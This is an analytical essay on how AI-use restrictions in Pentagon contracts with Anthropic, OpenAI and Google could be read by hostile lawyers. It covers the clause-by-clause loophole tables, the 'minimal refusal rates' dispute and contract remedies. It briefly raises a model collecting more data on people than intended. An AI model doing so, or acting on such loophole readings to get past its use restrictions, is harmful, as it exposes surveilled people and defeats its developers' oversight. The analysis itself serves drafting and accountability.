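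The students also tended to predict that courts would agree with them, though this effect was smaller, at under 0.2 points per step in the two cases with published estimates. This bias can affect the developer as well as the customer. A developer deciding whether to terminate a contract has to estimate its chance of winning in court, and its lawyers may overestimate that chance because they want to win. In the earlier example, with damages of $200 million and a benefit of $100 million, the developer needed better than a two-thirds chance. If its real chance is 60% and its lawyers believe it is 70%, it will terminate and lose $20 million on average.

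### Drafters who think they were clear

People disagree about contract language even when they have nothing to gain, and they usually don't realize how much. For *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson gave insurance disputes to 120 people in a park and 64 state and federal judges at a conference. In one, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the injury. In the other, a ski resort's blasting shook a nearby house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Each participant answered one question and then estimated how many of 100 similar people would agree.

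| Readers | Disputed term | Said the term applied | Average overestimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 laypeople | Pollution | 45% | 19.4 points |
| 60 laypeople | Earth movement | 40% | 23.5 points |
| 33 judges | Pollution | 12% | 25.9 points |
| 31 judges | Earth movement | 23% | 15.0 points |

The judges agreed with one another more than the laypeople did, but judges who held the minority view had little idea that it was one. The 23% of judges who thought blasting counted as earth movement expected, on average, 71% of judges to agree with them.

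Half of the laypeople read a version in which "yes" meant the insurer had to pay, and the other half read one in which "yes" meant it did not. The two groups gave about the same answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the law-student results, because the people in the park probably didn't care much whether a fictional insurer paid, and with only 30 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

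*Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 1,380 people recruited online and 25 insurance terms. Participants overestimated agreement by 15 points on average in the cases designed to be controversial. The researchers also overestimated agreement, since only 72% of answers matched their view in the cases they thought the policy clearly did not cover.

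They also gave participants definitions, which Solan and colleagues had mostly not done. One policy covered "wind damage," defined as damage from wind speeds of at least 55 miles per hour. In the controversial case, a wind of that speed drove waves into a house, and the waves damaged the roof. The definition specified how strong the wind had to be, but readers could still disagree about whether the damage came "from" the wind. Similarly, if a policy sets a limit of 1,000 location records, readers can still argue about the meaning of "process" or "person."

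If a vendor's lawyers find their own restriction clear, they are therefore probably overestimating how many people would read it their way. Trying to be careful may not help much. In a 1994 study by Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement, cited by Solan and colleagues, students kept overestimating agreement even after the researchers told them about the bias. Showing the clause to people who did not write it is a better check.

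US judges generally refuse to let a party contradict a clear term with evidence of the negotiations. If a judge wrongly thinks everyone would read "surveillance" narrowly, the vendor may never get to show the emails in which it explained the broader meaning. If the judge instead finds the term unclear, a traditional rule favors the party that did not draft it, which for a standard usage policy is the customer.

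Solan and colleagues recommend that courts apply another rule more often. If one party knows at signing that the other understands a term differently, and the other is unaware of the disagreement, the unaware party's meaning prevails. A vendor could benefit by giving the customer its own reading in writing before signing. A customer that says nothing would then find it harder to assert a narrower reading later.

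### Using a language model to attack a clause

A vendor could also ask a language model how people will read its draft. In a similar test, Waldon and colleagues asked a leading model of the time to predict how much their participants would agree about each insurance dispute. Its predictions were unreliable when it received only instructions. They improved markedly when the researchers added examples from their human data, but they were still far from reliable.

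That failure is a poor guide to current models, which have improved enormously since 2023, but the method is still sensible. Before relying on a model's estimate that 90% of readers would call something surveillance, a vendor should check the model against clauses for which it already has answers from real people.

Finding a loophole, unlike predicting a vote, requires the model to produce only one permissive reading that the drafter missed. The drafter can then judge whether a lawyer could defend it. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. The danger is that the model misses a reading, because its failure to find a loophole does not show that none exists.

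In the human experiments, people read a text differently depending on which side they favored, so a vendor should ask a model for more than the best interpretation. The vendor could describe the customer's goal and ask for the most permissive reading that the customer's lawyer could defend, then separately ask how an ordinary reader would understand the same words. A phrase that gets very different answers would be worth rewriting. Models may not respond to these framings as law students did, but trying both takes little effort.

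It would also make sense to use several models and ask each one more than once, because a single confident answer can hide disagreement, as the judges' answers did. A developer should be especially careful about relying on its own model, which it may have trained to interpret the policy the way the developer does.

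## What the AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 say

The companies that sold AI to the Pentagon in 2025 and 2026 had little time to test their wording on outside readers. OpenAI began negotiating its agreement for classified networks on a Wednesday and signed it that Friday, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Sam Altman soon admitted that this was too fast. The haste shows in the published text, which calls FISA the "Foreign Intelligence and Surveillance Act" in one place and the "FISA Act" in another. These slips don't change what the contract allows, but the text has larger problems that might have been caught with another week.

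### How much of the text is public

None of the vendors appears to have published a whole contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the most contract text, with two paragraphs from February and two bullet points from an amendment the company announced on March 2. The district court's opinion describes Anthropic's military restrictions in a few words, and press reports have quoted a few phrases from Google's agreement. The papers that The Intercept sued for include only one contract for classified networks, OpenAI's, and in September 2026 the outlet was still waiting for the others.

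Every reading of these clauses is therefore provisional. A definition on an unpublished page could close a loophole, and an order-of-precedence clause, which settles which part of a contract prevails when two parts conflict, could create one.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

In September 2025, Semafor reported a complaint from officials that Anthropic's usage policy banned "domestic surveillance" without defining it. The complaint was fair, because a contractor who wanted to obey the policy could not tell whether it covered, for example, searching public social media posts for threats against a courthouse.

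The version of the policy for military work was looser. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." The court took those words from Anthropic's filings, so they may not be the clause's actual wording. Thezvi describes the second restriction differently, as a ban on autonomous weapons "without a human in the kill chain."

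The difference between the two descriptions of the clause could matter a great deal to a hostile reader. If the clause forbids "lethal autonomous warfare," the customer could argue that a drone sent to destroy unoccupied radar trucks is not lethal. If it requires a human in the kill chain, the customer could argue that the officer who released the drone over a certain area was in the chain. Neither description sets a number for "mass" surveillance. As far as outsiders can judge, Anthropic's public position has been firmer than its wording.

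Both restrictions do have one strength that OpenAI's February text lacks. They do not refer to the law, so a customer's lawyer cannot prove that the contract allows a use just by showing that the use is lawful. The Pentagon objected to this. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in his memo recommending action against Anthropic that its terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law."

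### What the emails show

The Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" of Claude for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors. Amodei and Michael argued about this by email from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026, and traded draft clauses. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the emails became public on June 30 as part of a 346-page court file. The court's account of the negotiations describes the drafts without quoting them, so the two men's reasons are easier to follow than their wording.

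Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also worried that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended." This second concern has received less attention, but it matters for drafting because a ban on intentional surveillance would not cover a model that collects too much on its own.

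The Pentagon responded publicly that the restriction was unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)," as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei replied to Michael that US law permits domestic surveillance. Both could be right, because American law has no standard definition of "mass domestic surveillance" and each side could define it to suit its claim.

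If the ban only repeated the law, though, the Pentagon should have had little reason to reject it. One explanation is that the department expected to do things that Anthropic would call mass surveillance but the department's own lawyers would not. Another is that it objected to any limit written by a vendor. Defense Secretary Hegseth's remarks support the second explanation. At a meeting on February 24 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," according to the court, but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

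Amodei's argument on weapons was about reliability. In an email of January 15, he wrote that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Michael called the limits "just not workable." He also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

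That is a reasonable view for a military official, since the same radar and launcher can protect a base or support an attack. But the department makes this distinction in its own directive on autonomous weapons, which has exemptions for defending bases and crewed vehicles. A vendor could have proposed an exception in the same words, and the Pentagon would have found it harder to call them unworkable.

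The argument over exceptions did lasting damage. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders stated at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. In his memo, he recast this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain." The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond its usage policy.

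This shows the risk of an overbroad rule with exceptions on request. Such a rule may be the vendor's best protection when the customer has time to wait, as the agency planning for a flood does. Having to request an exception during a missile attack sounds absurd, and a customer that dislikes the rule will choose that example. The vendor should write the urgent exceptions into the contract and keep the request procedure for uses that can wait a day.

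### "As appropriate"

Part of one clause from the Pentagon's side of the negotiation is public. According to thezvi, citing Michael, the department would have promised to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and to "retain the ability to override or disable the AI system...as appropriate." Anthropic's lawyers objected that "as appropriate" would let the department out of the promise.

The phrase "as appropriate" could modify either "override or disable" or "retain." In the first reading, the department must always keep an off switch and use it when that makes sense, which is harmless. In the second, the department must keep an off switch only when it thinks one is appropriate. Thezvi plausibly suggests that the department might then remove the switch so that an enemy could not use it. That might be a sensible military decision, but the clause would not require anything under this reading.

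A drafter could fix this by splitting the sentence, so that the department keeps the switch at all times and uses it when appropriate. In the version Michael described, the department "affirms" that it will do these things. "Shall" would be safer, because a lawyer might call "affirms" a statement of current policy.

By mid-February the wording itself had become a problem. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) shows that Amodei opened a February 15 email by saying that some of Anthropic's intent may have been "lost in the back and forth on legal language." On February 26 he told Michael that the department's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines." The government broke with the company the next day. But on March 4, after reviewing another draft with the department's attorneys, Michael wrote, "I think we are very close here."

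### OpenAI's first surveillance clause

OpenAI's February agreement lets the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes" and then adds limits. OpenAI published the one paragraph that limits surveillance, but not most of the contract.

Its first sentence requires that any handling of "private information" for intelligence comply with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and "applicable DoD directives." The Pentagon already had to obey all of these, so the sentence doesn't prohibit anything that was lawful before, though it may give OpenAI a contractual complaint if the department breaks the law.

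The phrase "private information" is also narrower than it looks. The Defense Department's intelligence manual treats data that anyone can buy as publicly available. A hostile reader could therefore argue that the paragraph does not apply to a year of phone-location records bought from a broker, because they are not private information.

The second sentence bars "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities." The final phrase is grammatically odd and probably weakens the ban more than "unconstrained" does, because it supports the argument that monitoring is constrained whenever it complies with the listed laws. On that reading, the sentence bans only unlawful monitoring, which the previous sentence had already banned. Tech Policy Press argues more generally that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance lawful, so a promise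 to follow the law doesn't rule it out.

The third sentence bars using the model for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law." The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law, except where Congress has authorized it, as in the Insurrection Act. If a president invoked the Insurrection Act and sent troops into a city, the contract would probably permit the soldiers to use the model.

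OpenAI read its own clause much more strictly. A spokesperson, Waters, said that in practical terms it meant the system could not collect or analyze Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way," as techyes reported. That wording would have been a better contract term than the one OpenAI signed, because it covers analysis as well as collection and does not mention the law. It has much less force as a statement to the press after signing. Under the rule that Solan and colleagues want courts to apply more often, a party's understanding prevails only if the other side knew of it when they signed.

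### The March amendment

OpenAI and the Pentagon added two bullet points within days. The first concerns domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals," for which the system "shall not be intentionally used." The second begins "For the avoidance of doubt" and states that "the Department understands this limitation" to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring," including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information."

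The mention of purchased data is the most important change. Without it, an agency could argue that analyzing records it bought is not surveillance. The new text covers "use" as well as "procurement," so the department cannot avoid the restriction by saying that somebody else bought the records. It also removes the word "private" and the loophole that word created.

Several weak points remain. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude from the ban whatever the model finds about a person while someone else is the target, and the department's own rules treat such results as incidental even when it expects them. The phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out foreign students and most other temporary visitors. The first bullet opens with "Consistent with applicable laws," which a hostile reader could use, like "consistent with these authorities," to argue that the ban prohibits only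 what the law already prohibits.

OpenAI also reported that the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This could be a better protection than either bullet because it restricts who uses the system, which a vendor can check from account records. It would also exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency, which has bought phone-location data in the past. But the promise is not in the two bullets, and OpenAI has not published its wording. That wording would determine, for example, whether the promise covers the intelligence staff of an Army command, or an employee elsewhere in the department who runs a search on the NSA's behalf.

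### Brad Carson's hostile reading

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, went through the amended text word by word, playing an "evil DOW General Counsel". Thezvi reproduces the exercise in full.

Carson began with "surveillance." FISA gives the word a special meaning, roughly the acquisition of the contents of communications with a device, and the amendment mentions FISA by name. The evil lawyer would say that the contract uses the word in the same sense, so running purchased location data, browsing histories and behavioral records through a model is "only data analysis" because it acquires no communication. On this reading, the department has promised not to conduct surveillance using this material, but it does not consider analyzing the material to be surveillance.

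Carson found "tracking" and "monitoring" harder to interpret because, as far as he could recall, neither is a term of art. He read both as implying persistence, and tracking as also requiring a particular person as its target. On his reading, a one-time search for people who went to a mosque in Tulsa and also booked a trip to New York would be neither tracking nor monitoring, and neither would a list of everyone with a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day.

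Finally, Carson noticed the words "the Department understands." A drafter who wanted a flat prohibition would have written "this limitation prohibits." Carson's evil lawyer was not sure what the extra words did, but expected to find a reading that helped.

The first of these arguments has two weaknesses. FISA defines "electronic surveillance," but the contract uses only "surveillance." Also, if "surveillance" excluded purchased data, the phrase about commercially acquired information would add nothing to that word, and judges generally avoid readings that make words redundant. The evil lawyer could answer that the phrase still applies to tracking and monitoring, which is why the argument about persistence matters more.

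That argument is stronger, but it does not cover every one-time query. In the earlier example of the political meeting, the agency also wanted the attendees' home addresses and closest contacts. A list of who attended on one evening might not be tracking, but to work out where they live and whom they see most often, the model has to follow their phones over weeks or months. The analyst asks only once, but the data is persistent, and most people would call that tracking. The amendment probably forbids that part of the query, even if Carson's reading allows the list of attendees.

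The point about "understands" seems the weakest. The first bullet already contains a "shall not," and the second explains how far that prohibition extends. Recording the department's understanding could even help OpenAI, because the department would find it awkward to tell a judge later that it had understood something else.

Carson did not predict that the department would adopt this reading. His answer to whether it might was "Maybe."

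### The case for the amendment

Carson also thought the amendment was an improvement, "if executed in good faith." Carson wrote that language models would greatly speed up the analysis of commercial databases about Americans. A contract that puts any limit on such analysis goes further than Congress has.

The amendment may also have value even if it would not win in court. Thezvi explains that both sides cared about the wording partly because of its implications for technical controls. If a contract permits all lawful uses without exception, a vendor that builds its system to refuse a lawful request may be in breach. If the contract forbids a use, the vendor has a legal basis for making the model refuse it. Thezvi concludes that the new text would not hold against Carson's evil lawyer, but that it justifies OpenAI in building safeguards based on its own interpretation.

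That seems right, and it changes how a vendor should judge a clause. Once the vendor has refused a use, a restriction with only an even chance in court may be enough to defend the refusal, because the customer would have to bring the complaint. This benefit depends on the vendor running the controls itself. The district court found that Anthropic's restriction on its military work was "purely contractual," and the company had no technical means to enforce it.

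The amendment also undercuts one of the Pentagon's arguments. Department officials had insisted that no private company should set limits stricter than the law, but then signed a limit on purchased data that was stricter than the law required.

### "Analysis of bulk acquired data"

The Pentagon had reportedly just refused Anthropic something similar. Amodei wrote in an internal memo that near the end of the talks the department asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data." Coinlive, relaying an account of the memo, describes the phrase as a core safeguard against mass domestic surveillance. Thezvi, who relied partly on private sources, gives a compatible account in which Anthropic offered to allow work on material collected under FISA if it did not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. Thezvi says the department offered to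 give up most uses of "as appropriate" but insisted on that analysis.

This evidence comes largely from one side. Amodei wrote the memo for employees during a bitter dispute, and in it he also accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. Thezvi is openly sympathetic to Anthropic. The court record confirms that the two sides kept exchanging drafts, but the court's account of the talks does not mention the phrase.

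If the report is accurate, a difference in scope may explain why the department rejected Anthropic's wording and accepted OpenAI's a few days later. OpenAI's clause restricts watching people, through the words "tracking," "surveillance" and "monitoring," while Anthropic's restricted an operation on a kind of data, whatever the reason for it. Carson's one-time query about phones in Tulsa arguably falls outside OpenAI's clause, but it plainly falls under Anthropic's if the agency acquired the data in bulk. A lawyer who wanted to keep that query available would therefore accept OpenAI's clause and oppose Anthropic's.

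The department may instead have trusted OpenAI more, been too angry with Anthropic to give it anything, or wanted a quick deal after the public split. But a vendor can use the comparison without knowing which explanation is true. When a customer accepts a ban on a purpose but resists a ban on an operation, the second ban is probably the one that would affect its work.

### "Requires human control"

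One of OpenAI's stated red lines is no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract is narrower, providing that the system will not "independently direct" such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If none of these requires human control, the clause does not apply.

This condition may leave the clause with no effect. The department's directive refers to human judgment, and the United States has rejected the term "human control" in international talks. A hostile reader could therefore argue that no law, regulation or policy requires human control of any weapon, so the contract currently forbids nothing. A judge might treat the directive's requirement as close enough, but the Pentagon's lawyers could point to years of official statements in which American diplomats chose "judgment" over "control".

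The word "independently" also lets them argue that if a model ranks targets and an officer approves the list in bulk, the officer has directed the weapons and the model has only advised. The same sentence applies OpenAI's third red line, against automated high-stakes decisions, and has the same flaw, because it covers only decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities."

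The paragraph's last sentence cites the directive and provides that any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deployment. This is the most useful sentence in the paragraph because it also covers semi-autonomous systems and someone can check whether the tests took place. However, the word "rigorous" leaves the department to decide how much testing is enough.

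### Whether the cloud rules out a weapon

In addition to relying on this clause, OpenAI argues that its system cannot power a fully autonomous weapon because the contract covers only cloud deployment, with the model running in data centers. Such a weapon would need the model on board, which engineers call edge deployment.

The argument works for some weapons. A drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link cannot depend on a distant server, and neither can a gun that has a second or two to stop a missile. Keeping the model in a data center is a real barrier to its use in such weapons, and the vendor can confirm where its model runs without asking how the customer uses it.

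But the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computing happens. A model in a data center could study drone video, choose a parked truck as a target and send its coordinates to an armed drone overhead. A delay of several seconds would hardly matter because the truck isn't moving. According to thezvi, Anthropic considered the cloud limit irrelevant because it expected any such use of a large model to run in the cloud anyway.

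OpenAI's claim that the use "cannot happen" is too strong, because the cloud limit rules out only weapons that must work without a connection. A more complete restriction would also cover where the model's output may go.

### Whether the contract fixes the law

Several of these clauses depend on law that the executive branch can change, so it matters a lot which version of the law applies. Thezvi, who followed the debate closely, found that almost all the legal opinions rejected OpenAI's claim that later changes would not loosen the department's obligations.

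The published wording mostly supports the lawyers. Contracts that freeze a law usually include a phrase such as "as in effect on the date of this agreement," and the excerpts contain no such phrase. The surveillance paragraph refers to "applicable DoD directives" and "other applicable law," where "applicable" most naturally means whatever applies when the department uses the system. The weapons clause is in the present tense and covers cases where policy "requires" human control. If the policy stopped requiring it, the department would say that the clause no longer applied.

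The contract mentions the National Security Act "of 1947" and FISA "of 1978," but these years are only part of the laws' titles and do not help OpenAI. If the year fixed the text, the contract would incorporate FISA as Congress wrote it in 1978, without Section 702 or any other later amendment, and nobody seems to have argued for that. The contract gives no date for Executive Order 12333.

OpenAI's best evidence is the weapons directive, which the contract cites by date. Thezvi accepts that the date might lock in the directive's text but considers the directive little practical barrier. The date also appears only in the sentence about testing, so even if it locks in the testing requirement, it does not obviously lock in where "Department policy requires human control."

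President Trump has ordered a revision of the directive, so this question may arise in practice. If the new version drops the requirement of human judgment, OpenAI would argue that the 2023 requirement still binds the department. The department would argue that the testing duty survives, because the contract states it in full, and that everything else follows current policy. The department would have the better argument based on the published text.

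The contract may contain stronger language that OpenAI has not released. If so, publishing one more sentence could settle the matter, probably without revealing anything about military operations. OpenAI's statement might also be some evidence of what the parties meant, particularly if the department knew of that interpretation before signing and did not object.

Freezing the law in a contract can also leave out later protections. If Congress banned the purchase of Americans' location data, a contract tied strictly to the law of February 2026 would not include the ban, although the department would still have to obey it. A vendor that wants protection whether the law loosens or tightens has to ask for whichever version is stricter.

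### Google and the agreements since May

By early May 2026, seven companies had agreed to allow the military "any lawful use" of their technology on classified networks. Claw Times, relaying The Guardian, lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. For most of them, the public knows little about any limits on that use.

Press reports have quoted two parts of Google's agreement. One makes a limit on military use depend on "appropriate human oversight and control." The other denies Google any right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions.

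The first phrase at least includes the word "control," which the Pentagon has avoided elsewhere. But "appropriate" qualifies it, and the department could say that three of its own senior officials decide what is appropriate when they review a weapon. The second phrase makes it hard for Google to object. A hostile reader would say that the limit records what the parties expect and that Google has agreed not to enforce it. Google could answer that it gave up only a veto over operations, not the right to sue for breach of contract. That is a respectable argument, but a vendor should not have to make it. A few more words preserving Google's right to suspend service or end the contract would have avoided the question.

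The most contested text since then binds the vendor instead of the customer. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, September 2026) reported that contract papers released to The Intercept described a tool with "minimal refusal rates." The phrase appears in modification P00003, which expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI agreed to P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, according to 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

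OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that The Intercept had received an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the department had agreed to remove it. The evidence is mixed. The records request had asked for final contracts and excluded drafts, and none of the released papers carried a draft label. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon's spokesman made a narrower denial, saying that the phrase is not in any *current* contract, which leaves open whether an earlier one contained it.

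Whichever account is right, the phrase shows that a customer can attack a restriction by invoking a contractual limit on refusals. Suppose one clause gives the vendor full discretion over its safety controls and another requires minimal refusals. The customer would read "minimal" as close to zero and treat every refusal of a lawful request as a defect. The vendor would say that "minimal" means as few refusals as its safety controls allow. Unless the contract states which clause prevails, the customer can answer the vendor's breach claim with one of its own.

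### The clauses and their weak words

| Clause | Hostile reading | Word that permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans (described in court filings) | A search about one meeting is not large enough to count | "mass" |
| Anthropic: no lethal autonomous warfare (described in court filings) | A drone that attacks empty vehicles is not meant to kill | "lethal" |
| Pentagon draft for Anthropic: keep the ability to override or disable the system (partly public) | The department may remove the off switch when it sees fit | "as appropriate" |
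| OpenAI, February: no unconstrained monitoring of private information (excerpt) | Lawful monitoring is already constrained, and purchased data is not private | "consistent with," "private" |
| OpenAI, February: no domestic law enforcement (excerpt) | Troops may use the model once a president invokes an exception | "except" |
| OpenAI, March: no domestic surveillance of U.S. persons (excerpt) | Americans who turn up in a search about foreigners do not count | "intentionally" |
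| OpenAI, March: no tracking or monitoring with purchased data (excerpt) | A one-time query follows nobody | "tracking," "monitoring" |
| OpenAI, February: no independent direction of autonomous weapons (excerpt) | Policy requires human judgment, never human control | "requires" |
| Google: human oversight and control (phrases in press reports) | The department's own review decides how much is enough | "appropriate" |
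| OpenAI, P00003: minimal refusal rates (OpenAI denies agreeing to it) | Every refusal of a lawful request is a defect | "minimal" |

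## Who decides what a restriction means

When a developer and an agency disagree about what a word such as "monitoring" means, federal contract law lets the agency decide first and usually lets it keep using the model during the dispute. A judge may side with the developer, but perhaps years after the disputed use, and secrecy may prevent a judge from deciding the case at all.

### How a dispute would run

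Suppose a vendor sells a model directly to an agency under an ordinary procurement contract that forbids processing the location records of more than 1,000 people in any 30-day period. A former employee of the agency tells the vendor that analysts processed the records of 50,000. The agency answers that the records contain advertising IDs, and that an advertising ID is not a person.

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs this disagreement. The vendor begins by sending a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract. The claim may ask for an interpretation of a term rather than money. The officer must decide independently, but works for the customer and will normally consult its lawyers, who may have approved the query.

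The officer generally has 60 days to decide or to set a reasonable date for deciding, and the vendor may treat a missed deadline as a refusal. The vendor can then appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. For Pentagon contracts, the board is the Armed Services Board, which sits within the department but has independent judges. Both the board and the court consider the question without deferring to the officer. The losing side can then appeal to the Federal Circuit, so a hard-fought case can take several years.

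A vendor that wins its case may still be unable to stop the prohibited use. These tribunals mostly award money and generally cannot order an agency to stop doing something. They can declare what a term means, as the Federal Circuit confirmed in 1999 in a case brought by the defense contractor Alliant Techsystems. But they may decline to do so if a claim for money would be just as effective, and a vendor whose model processed too many location records has no obvious financial loss. Most of the harm falls on the people in the records, who have no contract to sue under.

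A developer that sells through another company is worse off. The Act lets only the company that holds the government contract bring a claim, so a supplier in Anthropic's position on the classified networks would have to persuade the prime contractor to bring one for it. A contractor that earns much of its revenue from the agency has little reason to agree.

### Performing while the dispute continues

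The standard disputes clause requires the contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work while a dispute is pending. The procurement rules have long barred the parties to a commercial contract from changing this term. The term sensibly prevents a contractor from switching off an air-traffic system over an unpaid invoice, but it would also require a contractor to keep a model running during a dispute over surveillance.

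A contractor may stop work if the government has committed a material breach, such as withholding large payments. But if a board later decides that the breach was not material, the agency can treat the contractor as the party in default and charge it the extra cost of a replacement. A stricter version of the clause, meant for work that is vital to national security, for example, requires the contractor to continue even when it claims a breach. Both rules add to the damages in the earlier calculation of when a developer should terminate.

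The government can end most contracts whenever it decides that is in its interest. It pays for the work already done and some closing costs. The contractor has no matching right unless the contract includes one.

A commercial AUP usually lets the developer suspend any account that it believes is in breach. In 2018, GSA adopted standard wording that overrides such terms in the commercial software agreements it accepts. Under that wording, the vendor may not suspend or revoke the government's rights on its own, and must file a claim while it continues to perform. A government contract can therefore include all of an AUP's prohibitions without letting the developer enforce them by suspension.

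A short contract is the simplest way out, because a vendor can decline to renew without proving a breach. However, government contracts often give the agency the option to extend, so a vendor that wants this exit should check who holds the option.

### GSA's AI clause

GSA's 2026 draft AI clause would have made many of these disputes pointless because it combined a broad license with priority over commercial terms. The AUP could not have forbidden a use that an agency had shown to be lawful, so nobody would have needed to decide whether "monitoring" covers a one-time query.

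GSA retreated from the broad license in its June revision, which was still a proposal open for comment. But an agency doesn't need that license to get much the same result. If the contract ranks the agency's description of the work above the vendor's AUP, and that description calls for the disputed use, the description prevails. Vendors should therefore negotiate where a prohibition ranks as well as how it is worded.

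### Other transactions

Most of these rules do not apply to an other transaction agreement. The Contract Disputes Act covers procurement contracts, and other transactions are not procurement contracts, so the parties write their own disputes clause. Many of these clauses send a disagreement to progressively more senior agency officials, the last of whom makes the final decision, so the customer decides the dispute. A vendor with enough bargaining power could instead ask for a right to suspend service, a deadline for the decision, or a decision-maker from outside the agency.

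It is less certain which court, if any, would hear the case afterwards. The Court of Federal Claims can hear suits for breach of a government contract, but judges have disagreed about when disputes over other transactions belong there. A vendor that gives up the standard process without writing a good replacement could have less protection than the Act would have given it.

The four AI companies that signed other transactions with the Pentagon in 2025 therefore had room to negotiate, but any terms they obtained may not last. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can award a follow-on production deal without a new competition. If it uses an ordinary procurement contract for that deal, the standard disputes clause applies.

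### Ambiguity and the drafter

If a judge does reach the question and finds the term ambiguous, the case may be decided by *contra proferentem*, the traditional rule that courts interpret ambiguous terms against the party that wrote them. The drafter could have been clear, and the rule keeps it from benefiting from vague wording. In federal contracting, the rule usually helps the contractor because the government writes most of the terms. The developer writes the AUP, however, so there the rule helps the agency.

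This makes a hostile reading easier to defend. If the agency's lawyers can show that "person" has two reasonable meanings and that nothing else settles which one applies, the rule may decide the question in the agency's favor. They do not have to show that the word plainly excludes an advertising ID.

Courts interpret ambiguous terms against the drafter only as a last resort, as the Supreme Court noted in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). A judge will usually look first at the rest of the contract and at how the parties behaved. An agency's secret practice shouldn't count in its favor, because the vendor must have known about the practice and accepted it. But a vendor that hears of a doubtful use and says nothing may be creating evidence for the agency's reading. It should object in writing even if it doesn't intend to terminate the contract.

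Under federal contract law, a company that sees a glaring ambiguity in the government's wording also has a duty to ask about it before bidding. It would be fair to hold an agency to the same duty when it sees one in a vendor's AUP, but courts developed the duty for contractors and may not apply it to agencies. A vendor could write it into the contract.

The rule has less force when both sides wrote the words. Anthropic and the Pentagon exchanged drafts for three months, and OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated the March amendment, so it would be hard to call either company the sole author of the language. A phrase that the Pentagon supplied, such as "as appropriate," might even count against the Pentagon. Many commercial contracts include a sentence stating that neither side is the drafter, and a developer has little reason to leave it out.

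### When secrecy ends the case

In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, at a fixed price. The work fell behind schedule and went over budget, and in 1991 the Navy terminated the contract for default. The companies argued that the government had caused the delay by withholding what it already knew about stealth technology. The lower courts found that they could not test this defense without exposing military secrets.

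In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they were when they went to court. The government could not recover the $1.35 billion it had paid for work it never accepted, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they sought.

For an AI vendor, the effect of this rule depends on who controls the model when the case begins. If the model runs on the agency's network, leaving the parties where they stand lets the disputed use continue. If the vendor hosts the model and has suspended service, the agency may sue for damages, and the vendor would argue that the agency broke the contract first, but the proof is classified. General Dynamics was in a position close to this. The agency might recover nothing, and the vendor might not recover its unpaid bills.

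An older rule can end a case before a court considers the evidence. After the Civil War, the estate of William Lloyd sued for wages, claiming that President Lincoln had hired him to spy in the South for $200 a month. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the Supreme Court barred the claim because both sides must have understood that the contract itself would stay secret. The Court applied the same rule in 2005 to two former Cold War spies who said the CIA had broken a promise to support them.

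The Pentagon has announced its agreements with the leading AI developers, so *Totten* probably does not bar a suit over them. A restriction in an agreement whose existence is classified would be much harder to enforce.

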